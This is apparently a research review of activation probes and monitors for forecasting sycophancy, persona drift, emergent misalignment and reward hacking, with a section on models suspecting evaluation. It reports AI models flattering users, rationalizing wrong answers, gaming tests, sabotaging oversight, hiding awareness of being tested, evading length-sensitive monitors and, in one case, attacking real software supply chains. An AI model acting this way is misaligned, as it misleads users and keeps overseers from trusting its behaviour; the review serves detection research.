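To build a probe that predicts when a model will give in to pushback, researchers ask the model a question, challenge its answer and record its second answer. A judge compares both answers with the correct one. The researchers label a conversation y = 1 if the model goes from right to wrong and y = 0 if it stays right. They then train a logistic regression to predict y from the model's activations.

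Genadi and colleagues did this for attention heads, MLPs and the residual stream. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. In Gemma-3, the best probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate and the best on an MLP was 97.3%. Probes on attention heads were highly accurate only for a small group of heads in the middle layers.

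An accuracy of 99.6% would be very surprising for a forecast, but the paper doesn't specify the token at which the probe reads the activations. The token matters because Gemma often begins its second answer by apologizing and saying that the user is right to question it. The outcome is mostly evident after those words, so reading the activations there would be much easier than forecasting.

Baez and colleagues read activations at the end of the finished reply. Their probes reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98, but classifiers that only counted words in the reply reached 0.84 to 0.97. Such probes detect sycophancy that has already happened. They are useful for checking replies before they reach the user, but their accuracy is little evidence of how well activations can predict sycophancy before the model replies.

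The way responses are labelled can also make a probe's accuracy misleading. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) report probes on sparse autoencoder features with 93% to 100% accuracy on familiar data. They got sycophantic responses from Google's Gemini by adding a false belief to the question, and non-sycophantic responses by leaving it out. If the probe's input included these original questions, it could succeed by detecting the added belief rather than sycophancy.

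To test whether their probes had found something that affects behaviour, Genadi and colleagues shifted the activations along each probe's direction:

h′ = h + ασ · w / ‖w‖

Here h is the activation, w the probe's weights, σ a scaling factor and α the strength of the shift. A negative α should make the model less likely to give in. The table shows the percentage of correct TruthfulQA answers that the models abandoned.

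| Change to the model | Gemma-3 4B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The result for Llama is strong, although a random direction produced about a third of the improvement. The result for Gemma is weak. The reported percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA, of which Gemma first answered about 86 correctly. If so, Gemma gave up 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The MLP probe classified almost perfectly in Gemma, but steering with it didn't reduce sycophancy.

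Genadi and colleagues tested whether their sycophancy probe was just detecting the truth of the model's answer by comparing its direction with one that other researchers had found for truthfulness. The two were slightly opposed, with an average cosine similarity of −0.22. Steering Gemma towards truthfulness improved both its first and second answers but barely changed how often it abandoned correct answers.

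### Before and during reasoning

A forecast of sycophancy has to be made before the model replies. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) tested how well a probe can predict sycophancy at the end of the prompt, and how much the prediction improves once the model starts reasoning. The study used four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and science questions that each model usually answered correctly when asked neutrally. A simulated user chatted for several turns about a personal stake or an uncertainty, then asked the question and suggested a wrong answer.

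In one conversation, the user mentioned that their grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and suggested that tidal waves, rather than earthquakes and volcanoes, were typical of the boundaries between tectonic plates. The model's reasoning began well, but in its fifth sentence it mentioned the village as a reason to favour the user's answer. Its odds went from about 220 to 1 in favour of the correct answer to about 11 to 1 in favour of the user's.

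Duszenko calls such a sentence a sycophantic anchor. To find anchors, he had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before a sentence and 20 times from just after it, and computed

Imp(k) = share correct before sentence k − share correct after sentence k

If 16 of 20 completions are correct before the sentence and 4 of 20 after it, the importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if the importance is at least 0.5.

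He then trained one probe on activations at the last token of the prompt and others on activations leading up to the end of the anchor. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, so guessing scores 50%. The last column shows how much of the final probe's advantage over guessing was already present at the prompt.

| Model | End of prompt | End of anchor | Gain in points | Advantage already present |
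|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 72.9% | 17.8 | 22% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7% | 78.4% | 11.7 | 59% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2% | 74.1% | 10.9 | 55% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% | 8.5 | 68% |

Duszenko describes the prompt accuracies as close to chance and concludes that sycophancy builds up during reasoning. The gains in accuracy support that conclusion, but the prompt also affects the risk of sycophancy, though it doesn't determine the outcome. Accuracies of 63% to 68% are above chance, and in three of the four models the prompt alone gave the probe more than half of its eventual advantage over chance.

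The experiment may also understate how well the prompt can predict sycophancy. It labels individual sentences, and the accuracies suggest that the probes were separating anchors from neutral sentences. An anchor and a neutral sentence in the same response follow the same prompt, so a probe at the end of that prompt gets identical activations for both and can't tell them apart. A probe there might still accurately predict whether the final answer will be sycophantic.

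Randomness limits any forecast from the prompt. Suppose a model gives a sycophantic answer to a certain prompt in 70% of samples. Even someone who knew this exactly would be right only 70% of the time about the next sample. If p is the sycophancy rate for a prompt, the best possible accuracy is the average over prompts of

max(p, 1 − p)

A fairer test would measure how well the probe predicts p itself. The existing data could support this test, because Duszenko's 20 completions from before the first sentence of reasoning can be used to estimate p for each conversation.

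This suggests that developers could estimate the risk from the prompt and update the estimate as the model reasons. Chan and colleagues likewise found that their probe for unsafe answers improved as the reasoning progressed. Developers would usually have time to act on a warning, since the anchors in the Llama model were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning.

The best signal to monitor depends on the model. When Duszenko lowered the importance threshold to 0.2, the activation probe scored 92% on Llama, compared with 77% for a word-count classifier. The two were within 3 points on both Qwen models, and the word-count classifier did better on Falcon, at 76% to 67%. Falcon combines attention with another mechanism that keeps its own internal memory. The probe didn't read that memory, and Duszenko suggests it may contain the missing signal.

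He also reports that, at the 0.5 threshold, 87% of sycophantic responses contained an anchor, compared with 13% of correct ones. Some of this difference comes from how the threshold works. If a model would answer correctly 80% of the time, one sentence can lower that rate by up to 80 points but raise it by at most 20, which is too little for the sentence to count as an anchor for correct reasoning.

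Feng and colleagues trained a tool that translates a layer's activations into probabilities for the next word, then used it to compare the model's original answer with the suggested one. In Qwen-2.5, the last layer already favoured the suggested answer before the model had produced any output. During the reasoning, this preference grew in some responses and reversed in others. The researchers grouped the responses by final answer, so each group's average had to end up favouring that answer. The starting points are therefore more informative than the end points, and they suggest that the outcome is partly predictable before the reply begins.

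### How reasoning can hide sycophancy

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the six models that Feng and colleagues tested. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B had originally answered correctly, reasoning cut the influence of a user's belief from 51% to 25%. With reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sycophancy rate instead rose from 8% to 17% on questions it had originally answered correctly and from 25% to 45% on those it had got wrong.

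When a model gave in to a suggested answer, its reasoning often made that answer look justified. On factual questions, its reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, before the conclusion switched to the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer. On subjective questions, it usually listed the advantages of the suggested position and left out the drawbacks. A reader who hadn't seen the model's neutral answer might find nothing wrong with such an argument.

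Surface features of a model's reasoning text are of little use for predicting sycophancy. The reasoning had about the same length, vocabulary, sentence structure and emotional tone with and without a suggestion. Even when reasoning led a model away from the suggested answer, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion. Duszenko found that the word "user" was ten times as common in sycophantic anchors as in correct ones, but a rule based on that word was only 50% to 56% accurate.

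A monitor that reads the model's reasoning needs to check whether the conclusion follows from it. A simpler check is to remove the user's opinion, ask the question again and compare the answers. This doubles the compute and works only when the opinion is easy to separate from the question, but it catches a changed answer even when the argument for it looks convincing.

### Agreement and praise

A predictor trained on one kind of sycophancy may miss others. O'Brien and colleagues used three older sets of questions to measure how often Gemma-2 2B chose the answer that matched the user's views. It did so 91% of the time on questions about language research, 90% on philosophy and 50% on politics. After they retrained the model to be less sycophantic, the first two rates fell to 50%, but the rate for politics rose to 80%, an increase that an average across the three sets would have hidden.

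Vennemeyer and colleagues asked whether agreement and praise share a mechanism. They used sums and simple facts that the model knew, varied whether the user's claim was correct, and added a compliment to some of the replies. This let them compare sycophantic agreement (repeating a false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and praise. For each behavior, they computed a direction from average activations, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal.

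In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with a similarity below 0.2 throughout. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 points across layers, while the rates of genuine agreement and praise each changed by an average of at most about 1 point.

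A single direction for agreement in general would also have produced that last result, so it doesn't prove that sycophantic and genuine agreement are independent. The unsteered model agreed with practically all of the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Steering it towards agreement could therefore only increase sycophantic agreement, and steering it away, which was the test for genuine agreement, could only reduce genuine agreement.

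The different directions in later layers are better evidence, but a model with one mechanism for agreement and a separate representation of truth would also have them. This is because sycophantic and genuine agreement differ, by definition, in whether the repeated claim is true. On the harder questions, where the model started with 49.8% sycophantic agreement and 6.2% genuine agreement, steering towards or away from sycophantic agreement affected it 4.5 times as much as it affected genuine agreement. However, genuine agreement still had little room to fall.

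The evidence for treating praise and agreement separately is stronger, because both started low and either could have risen. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards praise changed its rate by 39 points on average, while neither form of agreement changed by more than 8 points on average. In Qwen3-30B, praise changed by 9 points and agreement by less than half a point. The praise examples were artificial compliments, and Vennemeyer and colleagues had no realistic benchmark for flattery. Still, the results suggest that a probe trained on wrong answers may not detect exaggerated praise for a business plan.

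### Facts and opinions

Sycophantic agreement may come in several kinds. Baez and colleagues trained probes on cases where a model gave in about a fact and tested them on cases where it gave in about an opinion, then did the reverse. Each dataset had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations. A language model labelled them, and a person who checked a sample agreed with 88% of the labels. The table gives the probes' AUCs.

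| Model | Trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3 12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3 12B | Both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Probes trained on one type of sycophancy, about opinions or about facts, scored 0.06 to 0.07 lower on the other type in Gemma and 0.22 to 0.30 lower in Llama. Steering also transferred better in Gemma. Gemma's directions for the two types had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other type as on its own. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11. The opinion direction changed how often Llama gave in about opinions by up to 59 points, while the fact direction changed it by only 19.

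Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions in much the same way, while Llama represents them differently. The probe results alone would not establish this, because Llama may use different phrases when it gives in about a fact than when it gives in about an opinion, and a probe that reads finished replies could fail to transfer for that reason. Testing whether the word-count classifiers also fail to transfer would help show whether wording is the cause. The steering results are harder to explain by wording because they concern what the model does next.

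Even in Llama, one linear probe trained on both types had an AUC of 0.92 on each (last row of the table), which matters more for prediction than the dispute does. The two types can have different directions and still lie on the same side of a single boundary, so a developer who wants to catch both needs examples of both, but not necessarily two probes.

### Three proposed modes

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divide sycophancy by motive, proposing that a model may agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They wrote one system prompt for each motive, describing a person who has it, and a fourth describing a balanced, honest person. They then ran Gemma-2 9B with each of the four prompts on 948 situations in which someone is under social pressure to agree.

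Linear probes identified the mode with 100% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. Language models that judged only the replies identified the correct condition out of five about 58% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Jain and colleagues take this as evidence that similar behaviour hides distinct internal modes.

The two numbers measure different things. The probes read activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model replied, and every prompt for a given mode contained the same personality description. The researchers also subtracted the activation for the neutral description in the same situation, which leaves mainly the effect of changing the description. A classifier that counted words in the prompts would also be right every time. Perfect accuracy therefore shows that the model encodes which description is in the prompt.

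The researchers anticipated part of this objection and wrote 80 scenarios without personality descriptions, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral ones. New probes distinguished the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 and 100% at layer 22. But each mode had its own type of pressure. Warmth scenarios involved a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, approval scenarios a chance of promotion or recognition, and conflict-avoidance scenarios an angry opponent. A probe could therefore still score perfectly by recognizing what the prompt describes, now from the scenario instead of the system prompt. The control also lacks a word-count baseline.

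Transfer between the two sets is a harder test. At layer 18, probes trained on the personality descriptions scored 35% on the new scenarios, where guessing would give 33%. After the researchers adjusted each set to its own average and spread, accuracy rose to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at the best layer. The two sets evidently share something, which could be an internal mode but could also be similar meaning, since the description of the conflict-avoidant person mentions backlash and the matching scenarios contain hostile people. The researchers acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text of the situations.

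The approval-seeking mode has the most support from interventions. Adding its main directions to neutral runs reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour. The equivalent figure for conflict avoidance was 40%, and the results varied enormously between situations. Flattery was the only trait that clearly distinguished the replies. Both findings fit the split between praise and agreement at least as well as the split into three motives.

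The labels for these probes don't depend on whether the model gave in, so the probes can't show that knowing the mode helps to predict sycophancy. To test that, researchers could run the same prompt many times and sort the replies into warm, flattering, evasive and honest. Because the prompt would be the same each time, a probe that predicted the type of reply from activations at the reply's first few words would have to be using something other than the pressure the user applied.

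## Internal signals that precede persona drift and other misconduct

A model can go wrong during a conversation without anyone attacking it. After a long exchange about loneliness, a model that began as a careful assistant may claim a special bond with the user and encourage them to give up other company. Researchers use the term persona drift for cases like this, where the model stops acting as the assistant its developer trained and takes on another character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in activation space that measures how far a model has drifted.

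### Computing the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues started with 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and oracle. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model labelled how fully each response played the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the responses that did. They repeated the procedure with neutral system prompts, or none, to get a vector for the default assistant. The axis is the difference

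v = mean(default assistant) − mean(fully played roles)

A response's position on the axis is the projection ⟨h, v⟩, where h is the response's average activation and v is the axis vector scaled to length 1. A high value means the model is acting like the assistant.

Subtracting one average from another always gives a direction, even if that direction is unimportant in the model. As a check, Lu and colleagues ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on the role vectors alone. In all three models they studied (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), the main component had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default assistant was almost at the extreme of this component but well inside the range of the other components. The main component's cosine similarity with v was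 above 0.71 at each model's middle layer.

The axis seems to exist before assistant training. The researchers steered two base models, which have learned only to continue text, towards the assistant end of the axis. The models then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in religious terms.

### Conversations that move a model along the axis

To see what causes drift, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

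The researchers then tested whether the user's latest message predicts where the model's next response will fall. They embedded about 15,000 messages per model and used linear regression to predict the positions from the embeddings. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous response. Low positions followed messages in which users pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, asked what its experience felt like, disclosed emotional distress, or requested writing in a particular voice. Bounded tasks, technical questions and requests for edits kept the model near the assistant end.

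Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and not on where it was before. The low figure for change is compatible with this, but it would be low in many other cases too. Suppose the message explains 65% of the variance in position, the rest is independent noise, and the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.5. Then the message explains this much of the variance in the change:

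R² = 0.65(1 − 0.5)² / [2 · 0.65(1 − 0.5) + 2 · 0.35] ≈ 0.12

The value is small because a distressed user is usually still distressed one turn later, so most of the change between turns is noise. A regression on both the latest message and the previous position would show whether earlier drift affects the current position independently of the message. Some of the 53% to 77% must also come from differences between the four subjects, since a message about a software bug and one about grief lead to very different positions. The result is still useful to a developer who can't read activations, because the text alone gives a fair estimate of the model's next position.

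### From position to harmful answers

A separate experiment tested whether position predicts harmful answers. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 innocuous questions to make 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. The position of the first response correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second turn at r = 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model. Position therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variance in that rate.

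This result and the one about messages come from different experiments, so they shouldn't be combined. The drifting conversations didn't include this test of harmful requests, and the harm experiment used assigned roles instead of gradual drift. If both relationships held in the same conversations, and messages affected harm only by changing the model's position, the latest message would explain roughly 8% to 21% of the variance in harm.

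The roles of angel and demon show why the correlation isn't higher. Both are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. Any activation can be split into two parts,

h = p · v + u

where p is the position on the axis and u is everything perpendicular to it. The angel and the demon have similar values of p, so whatever makes one kind and the other cruel must lie in u. The construction of the axis makes this likely. Averaging hundreds of roles keeps what they share, which is that they aren't the assistant, while differences in morals partly cancel out.

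The axis is therefore better for ruling out harm than for predicting it. Responses near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, while those far from it were followed by a mixture of harmful and harmless ones. An alarm based on position would catch most harm that comes from role-play, but it would also flag many harmless personas, such as pirates and poets. It may also miss jailbreaks that disguise the request without changing the model's persona. In this experiment, a reader could immediately distinguish the angel from the demon using only the system prompt, so a fair test would compare the axis with a predictor based on the text of the first turn.

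### Capping the activations

Lu and colleagues tested whether position affects behaviour by preventing the model from drifting. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation only when its position falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the position up to 5. If the position is already 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-play data, which was close to the default assistant's average position. They applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

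The test used 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of these, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the persona. According to the paper, capping cut the rate by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Anthropic, which supported the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. At a 60% reduction, a model that had given harmful answers to 80% of the jailbreaks would still give harmful answers to 32% of them.

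The researchers used these results to choose the layers and threshold from many combinations, so the reduction on new jailbreaks may be somewhat smaller. Capping a random direction equally often would show how much of the effect is specific to this axis. Still, the result is stronger evidence than the correlation that position on the axis plays a causal role.

In replays of individual conversations, capping also prevented harm that nobody had tried to provoke. In one conversation, a user believed they were awakening Qwen's consciousness. Without the cap, Qwen told them they were "touching the edges of something real", even after they mentioned worried relatives. With the cap, it hedged and suggested healthier steps. The users in these cases were simulated or played by researchers, and all three models were open and ran without reasoning enabled. Models with reasoning might drift differently.

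### Features that become active after narrow fine-tuning

The Assistant Axis shows that a model has left its usual character. Knowing which character has replaced it would help predict what the model will do next. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report a possible signal of the new character, which they found while studying a side effect of fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues had discovered that GPT-4o became broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues got the same effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject. For instance, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

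The researchers compared the model before and after fine-tuning with a sparse autoencoder that has 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen on 44 test prompts, then steered the original model with the top 1,000. Ten features stood out because amplifying them caused misaligned answers and suppressing them in the fine-tuned models reduced such answers. The strongest, which the researchers call the toxic persona feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that assign a persona.

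The rise in this feature separated all of the misaligned models from all of the aligned ones. It helps predict which models are misaligned, but it doesn't identify which prompts will cause a bad answer. Some of the separation could be luck, because the search covered many features. With ten aligned and ten misaligned models, an irrelevant feature would rank all the misaligned ones higher once in 184,756 times, so a search through 2.1 million independent features would find about 11 that did so by chance. The steering results make chance an unlikely explanation.

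The feature also became more active before the misalignment test detected anything. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good data, its activity rose noticeably with as little as 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers first appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Each mixture produced a separate model, so the 5% model was not itself becoming misaligned. The increased activity indicated that more data of the same kind would be dangerous, which is useful when checking a training set.

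In another case, the feature was more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main test's 44 prompts, but it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests. The feature therefore gave some sign of misconduct that the main test missed.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature produced misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases. The weakened identity features fit the idea that misalignment involves leaving the assistant persona, but nobody has measured how well the Assistant Axis predicts misalignment.

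Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, a judge could readily detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment test, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still came in the top 100, but someone would have to recognize them among the other 96.

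### Reward hacking in a new environment

Training can also teach a model to reward hack, which means scoring well on the measured goal without doing what the developer intended. For example, a model might alter a test so that faulty code passes. Reward hacking might occur in many settings, so a useful predictor should also work in settings it wasn't trained on.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a detector on one kind of hacking and tested it on others. When it was trained on sycophancy and tested on needlessly long answers, or the reverse, its AUC was 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training or the test involved gaming a coding task, the AUC fell to 0.55 to 0.62, little better than guessing. Yet training a model to be sycophantic raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%, so hacking can spread to tasks where the detector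 barely works.

Studies of directions inside the model report better transfer, but mostly for interventions. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used synthetic examples from Bergen and colleagues to compute a direction for reward hacking, and also trained a probe on the model's own prohibited and permitted tool calls. It then penalized activations along such a direction during training. This suppressed cheating in Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, and the improvement carried over to chess. The models trained with this penalty peeked at forbidden information at a rate of at most 0.004. Removing the prohibited attempts from training did not reliably work.

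The chess result shows that a trained habit generalized, but not that a probe trained on Countdown could predict which chess games a model would cheat in. To test that, researchers would have to freeze the probe and run it on chess games played by a model that still cheats.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, looked more closely at the moments before a hack. They used 103 long transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B attempting programming tasks whose tests contained deliberate errors, so that only cheating could pass them. The model cheated successfully in 42. Another model labelled passages in which Qwen decided to hack and passages in which it declined. From each class they subtracted the average of the other passages in the same transcript, which gave the directions v_hack and v_decline, and then computed

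u ∝ v_hack / ‖v_hack‖ − v_decline / ‖v_decline‖

The second term removes a likely false signal. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, probably because both kinds of passage occur when the model is about to finish reasoning and act. A probe that compared hacks only with ordinary reasoning could therefore score well by detecting that a decision was near.

Meek and colleagues noticed that the projection onto u was especially volatile just before a hack. They suggest that the highest value in a stretch of reasoning may predict a hack better than the average, just as averaging over a long prompt can hide a brief attack. They also capped activations along u, this time with an upper limit, which reduced hacking while barely reducing the model's abilities. Steering directions from the coding tasks reduced hacking in natural-language tasks too. As with chess, this result shows the effect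 of intervening, not how well the direction predicts hacks.

A reward-hacking probe can look better than it is, because it may be tracking response length or detecting only hacks that a simple text search would also find. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that probes reading the last token, or an average over all tokens, were very sensitive to response length. As responses grew longer during training, the model easily evaded them. In *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, probes on a small model detected a planted loophole almost perfectly, but so did string matching on the output. That model learned only obvious hacks, so the result might differ for subtle ones.

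Reward hacking also depends on opportunity. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* studied agents in a simulated household and an online shop, and found that a learned tendency to hack appeared especially when the environment offered a way to earn reward without doing the task. A monitor that reads only activations can't detect whether such an opportunity exists, so the paper recommends combining activations with information about the agent's situation.

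### Suspicion of being tested

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could affect nearly all of these measurements, because the model may then behave better than usual, or at least differently. Recent models often suspect this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

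A condition present in 96% of test cases is almost useless for telling them apart. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time when it suspects it is being tested and 6% of the time when it doesn't. In 1,000 test runs, the 960 with suspicion would produce about 19 failures and the other 40 would produce about 2. Two failures in 40 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 17%, so there would be too few runs without suspicion to detect the threefold difference.

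The difference would still matter after release. With T for suspicion of a test and F for failure,

P(F) = P(F | T) · P(T) + P(F | not T) · P(not T)

The failure rate during testing is therefore 0.02 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.04, or about 2.2%. If only 5% of real conversations arouse suspicion, the failure rate in use is 5.8%. The developer would underestimate that rate by a factor of more than two and a half, even with millions of test runs.

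These failure rates are invented, because the real ones are largely unknown. The 96% also includes runs in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, without necessarily believing it or acting on it. Anthropic used a stricter measure for the same model, in which an investigator reads the model's internal states and a judge decides whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of audit transcripts met this standard, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, but that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed behaviour. At 43%, there would be plenty of transcripts that met the standard and plenty that didn't, so the two groups could be compared. But scenarios that look like tests may also be more extreme than the others, so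 a simple comparison could mislead.

Changing a model's suspicion that it is being tested, while keeping the scenario fixed, would separate the effect of suspicion from the effect of the scenario. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. This suggests that tests make at least some models look safer than they are.

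Reading what a model writes may not be enough to tell whether it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to detect unstated awareness and to test its effects with steering.

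A model that suspects it is being tested isn't always more careful. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software supply chain during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. A model may be less likely to misbehave if it believes it is being graded, but more likely to excuse misconduct if it believes the victims aren't real. If a predictor combined both beliefs under "suspicion of being tested", their effects could cancel out, even if each was large.

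The same problem affects probes for other failures, since researchers usually train them on transcripts from tests. If nearly all of the transcripts come from a model that suspects a test, the probe's training data includes very few examples of the failure without that suspicion. A held-out set of similar tests would not expose the gap. Researchers could check for it by suppressing the suspicion in half of the test runs and comparing the probe's AUC and error rates across the halves.

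## What a predictor is worth when failures are rare

Most of the predictors described so far were tested on data in which failures or attacks were common, often half of the examples. In ordinary use failures can be far rarer, and then most alarms from even a good predictor are false.

Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 leads to a failure, and a predictor catches 80% of failures but also flags 1% of harmless prompts. Out of a million prompts, 1,000 lead to failures, and the predictor flags 800 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. Only 800 of the 10,790 flagged prompts lead to a failure, a precision of about 7%. In general,

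precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where π is the base rate, TPR the share of failures that the predictor catches, and FPR the share of harmless prompts that it flags.

The flagged prompts are still about 74 times as likely to lead to a failure as the average prompt. They make up 1.1% of the traffic and account for 80% of the failures. About one in 5,000 unflagged prompts leads to a failure.

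A flag multiplies the odds of failure by TPR / FPR, which is 80 in this example. When failures are rare, cutting false alarms therefore helps more than catching a few more failures. Catching every failure would raise the predictor's precision only to 9%, but halving its false alarms would raise it to 14%. In an extreme case from *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad citations, but at a base rate of 2%, fewer than 3% of their flags would be correct.

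### Blocking, reviewing and testing

A developer who blocked every flagged prompt in the example would turn away about 12 harmless prompts for each failure prevented. On a service with 10 million prompts a day, that means nearly 100,000 wrongful refusals. Blocking is worthwhile only if a failure does more than 12 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal, which is easily true of help with a biological weapon but not of flattery about a poem.

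More false alarms are acceptable when the response to each one is less disruptive. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of calling a customer back before a large bank transfer, which may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. It also suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where the base rate is higher. A developer could similarly limit checks to a slice of prompts where failures are more common. If 1% of prompts in a slice led to failures, the predictor's precision there would be 45%. This assumes that the predictor works as well inside the slice as outside, which is optimistic, because harmless prompts in a risky slice tend to look more like the dangerous ones.

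The same predictor is very useful for choosing what to review. Reviewers who read all 10,790 flagged prompts would find 800 failures, compared with about 11 in a random sample of that size. Flagged prompts are also good for testing, since a developer can run the model on each one many times without inconveniencing anyone. But reviewers should read some unflagged prompts too, because that is where the failures the predictor missed are. In the example, they would find about one missed failure for every 5,000 unflagged prompts they read.

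OpenAI uses a monitor this way on its own coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, which went to human reviewers. Many of the alerts came from deliberate red-teaming. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is reassuring, but employees can report only the misconduct they notice.

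### Accuracy on balanced samples

Kirch and colleagues tested their probes on samples in which half the jailbreak attempts had succeeded, but the median success rate across attack types was between 2% and 26%, depending on the model. Suppose a probe catches 80% of the attacks that succeed and wrongly flags 20% of those that fail, so it is 80% accurate on a balanced sample. The table shows its precision at other success rates, next to the accuracy of always predicting that the attack will fail.

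| Share of attacks that succeed | Probe's accuracy | Probe's precision | Accuracy of the constant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 26% | 80% | 58% | 74% |
| 10% | 80% | 31% | 90% |
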